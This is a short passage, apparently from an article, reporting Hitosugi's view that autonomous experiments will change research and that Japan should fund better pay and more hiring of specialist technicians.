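Specialist technicians may become more important too. Hitosugi is certain that autonomous experiments will change how researchers work, and wants Japan to use its research money to pay them better. On the same slide, he calls for hiring technical staff who can do advanced experiments, maintain and develop the equipment, and work alongside the scientists.
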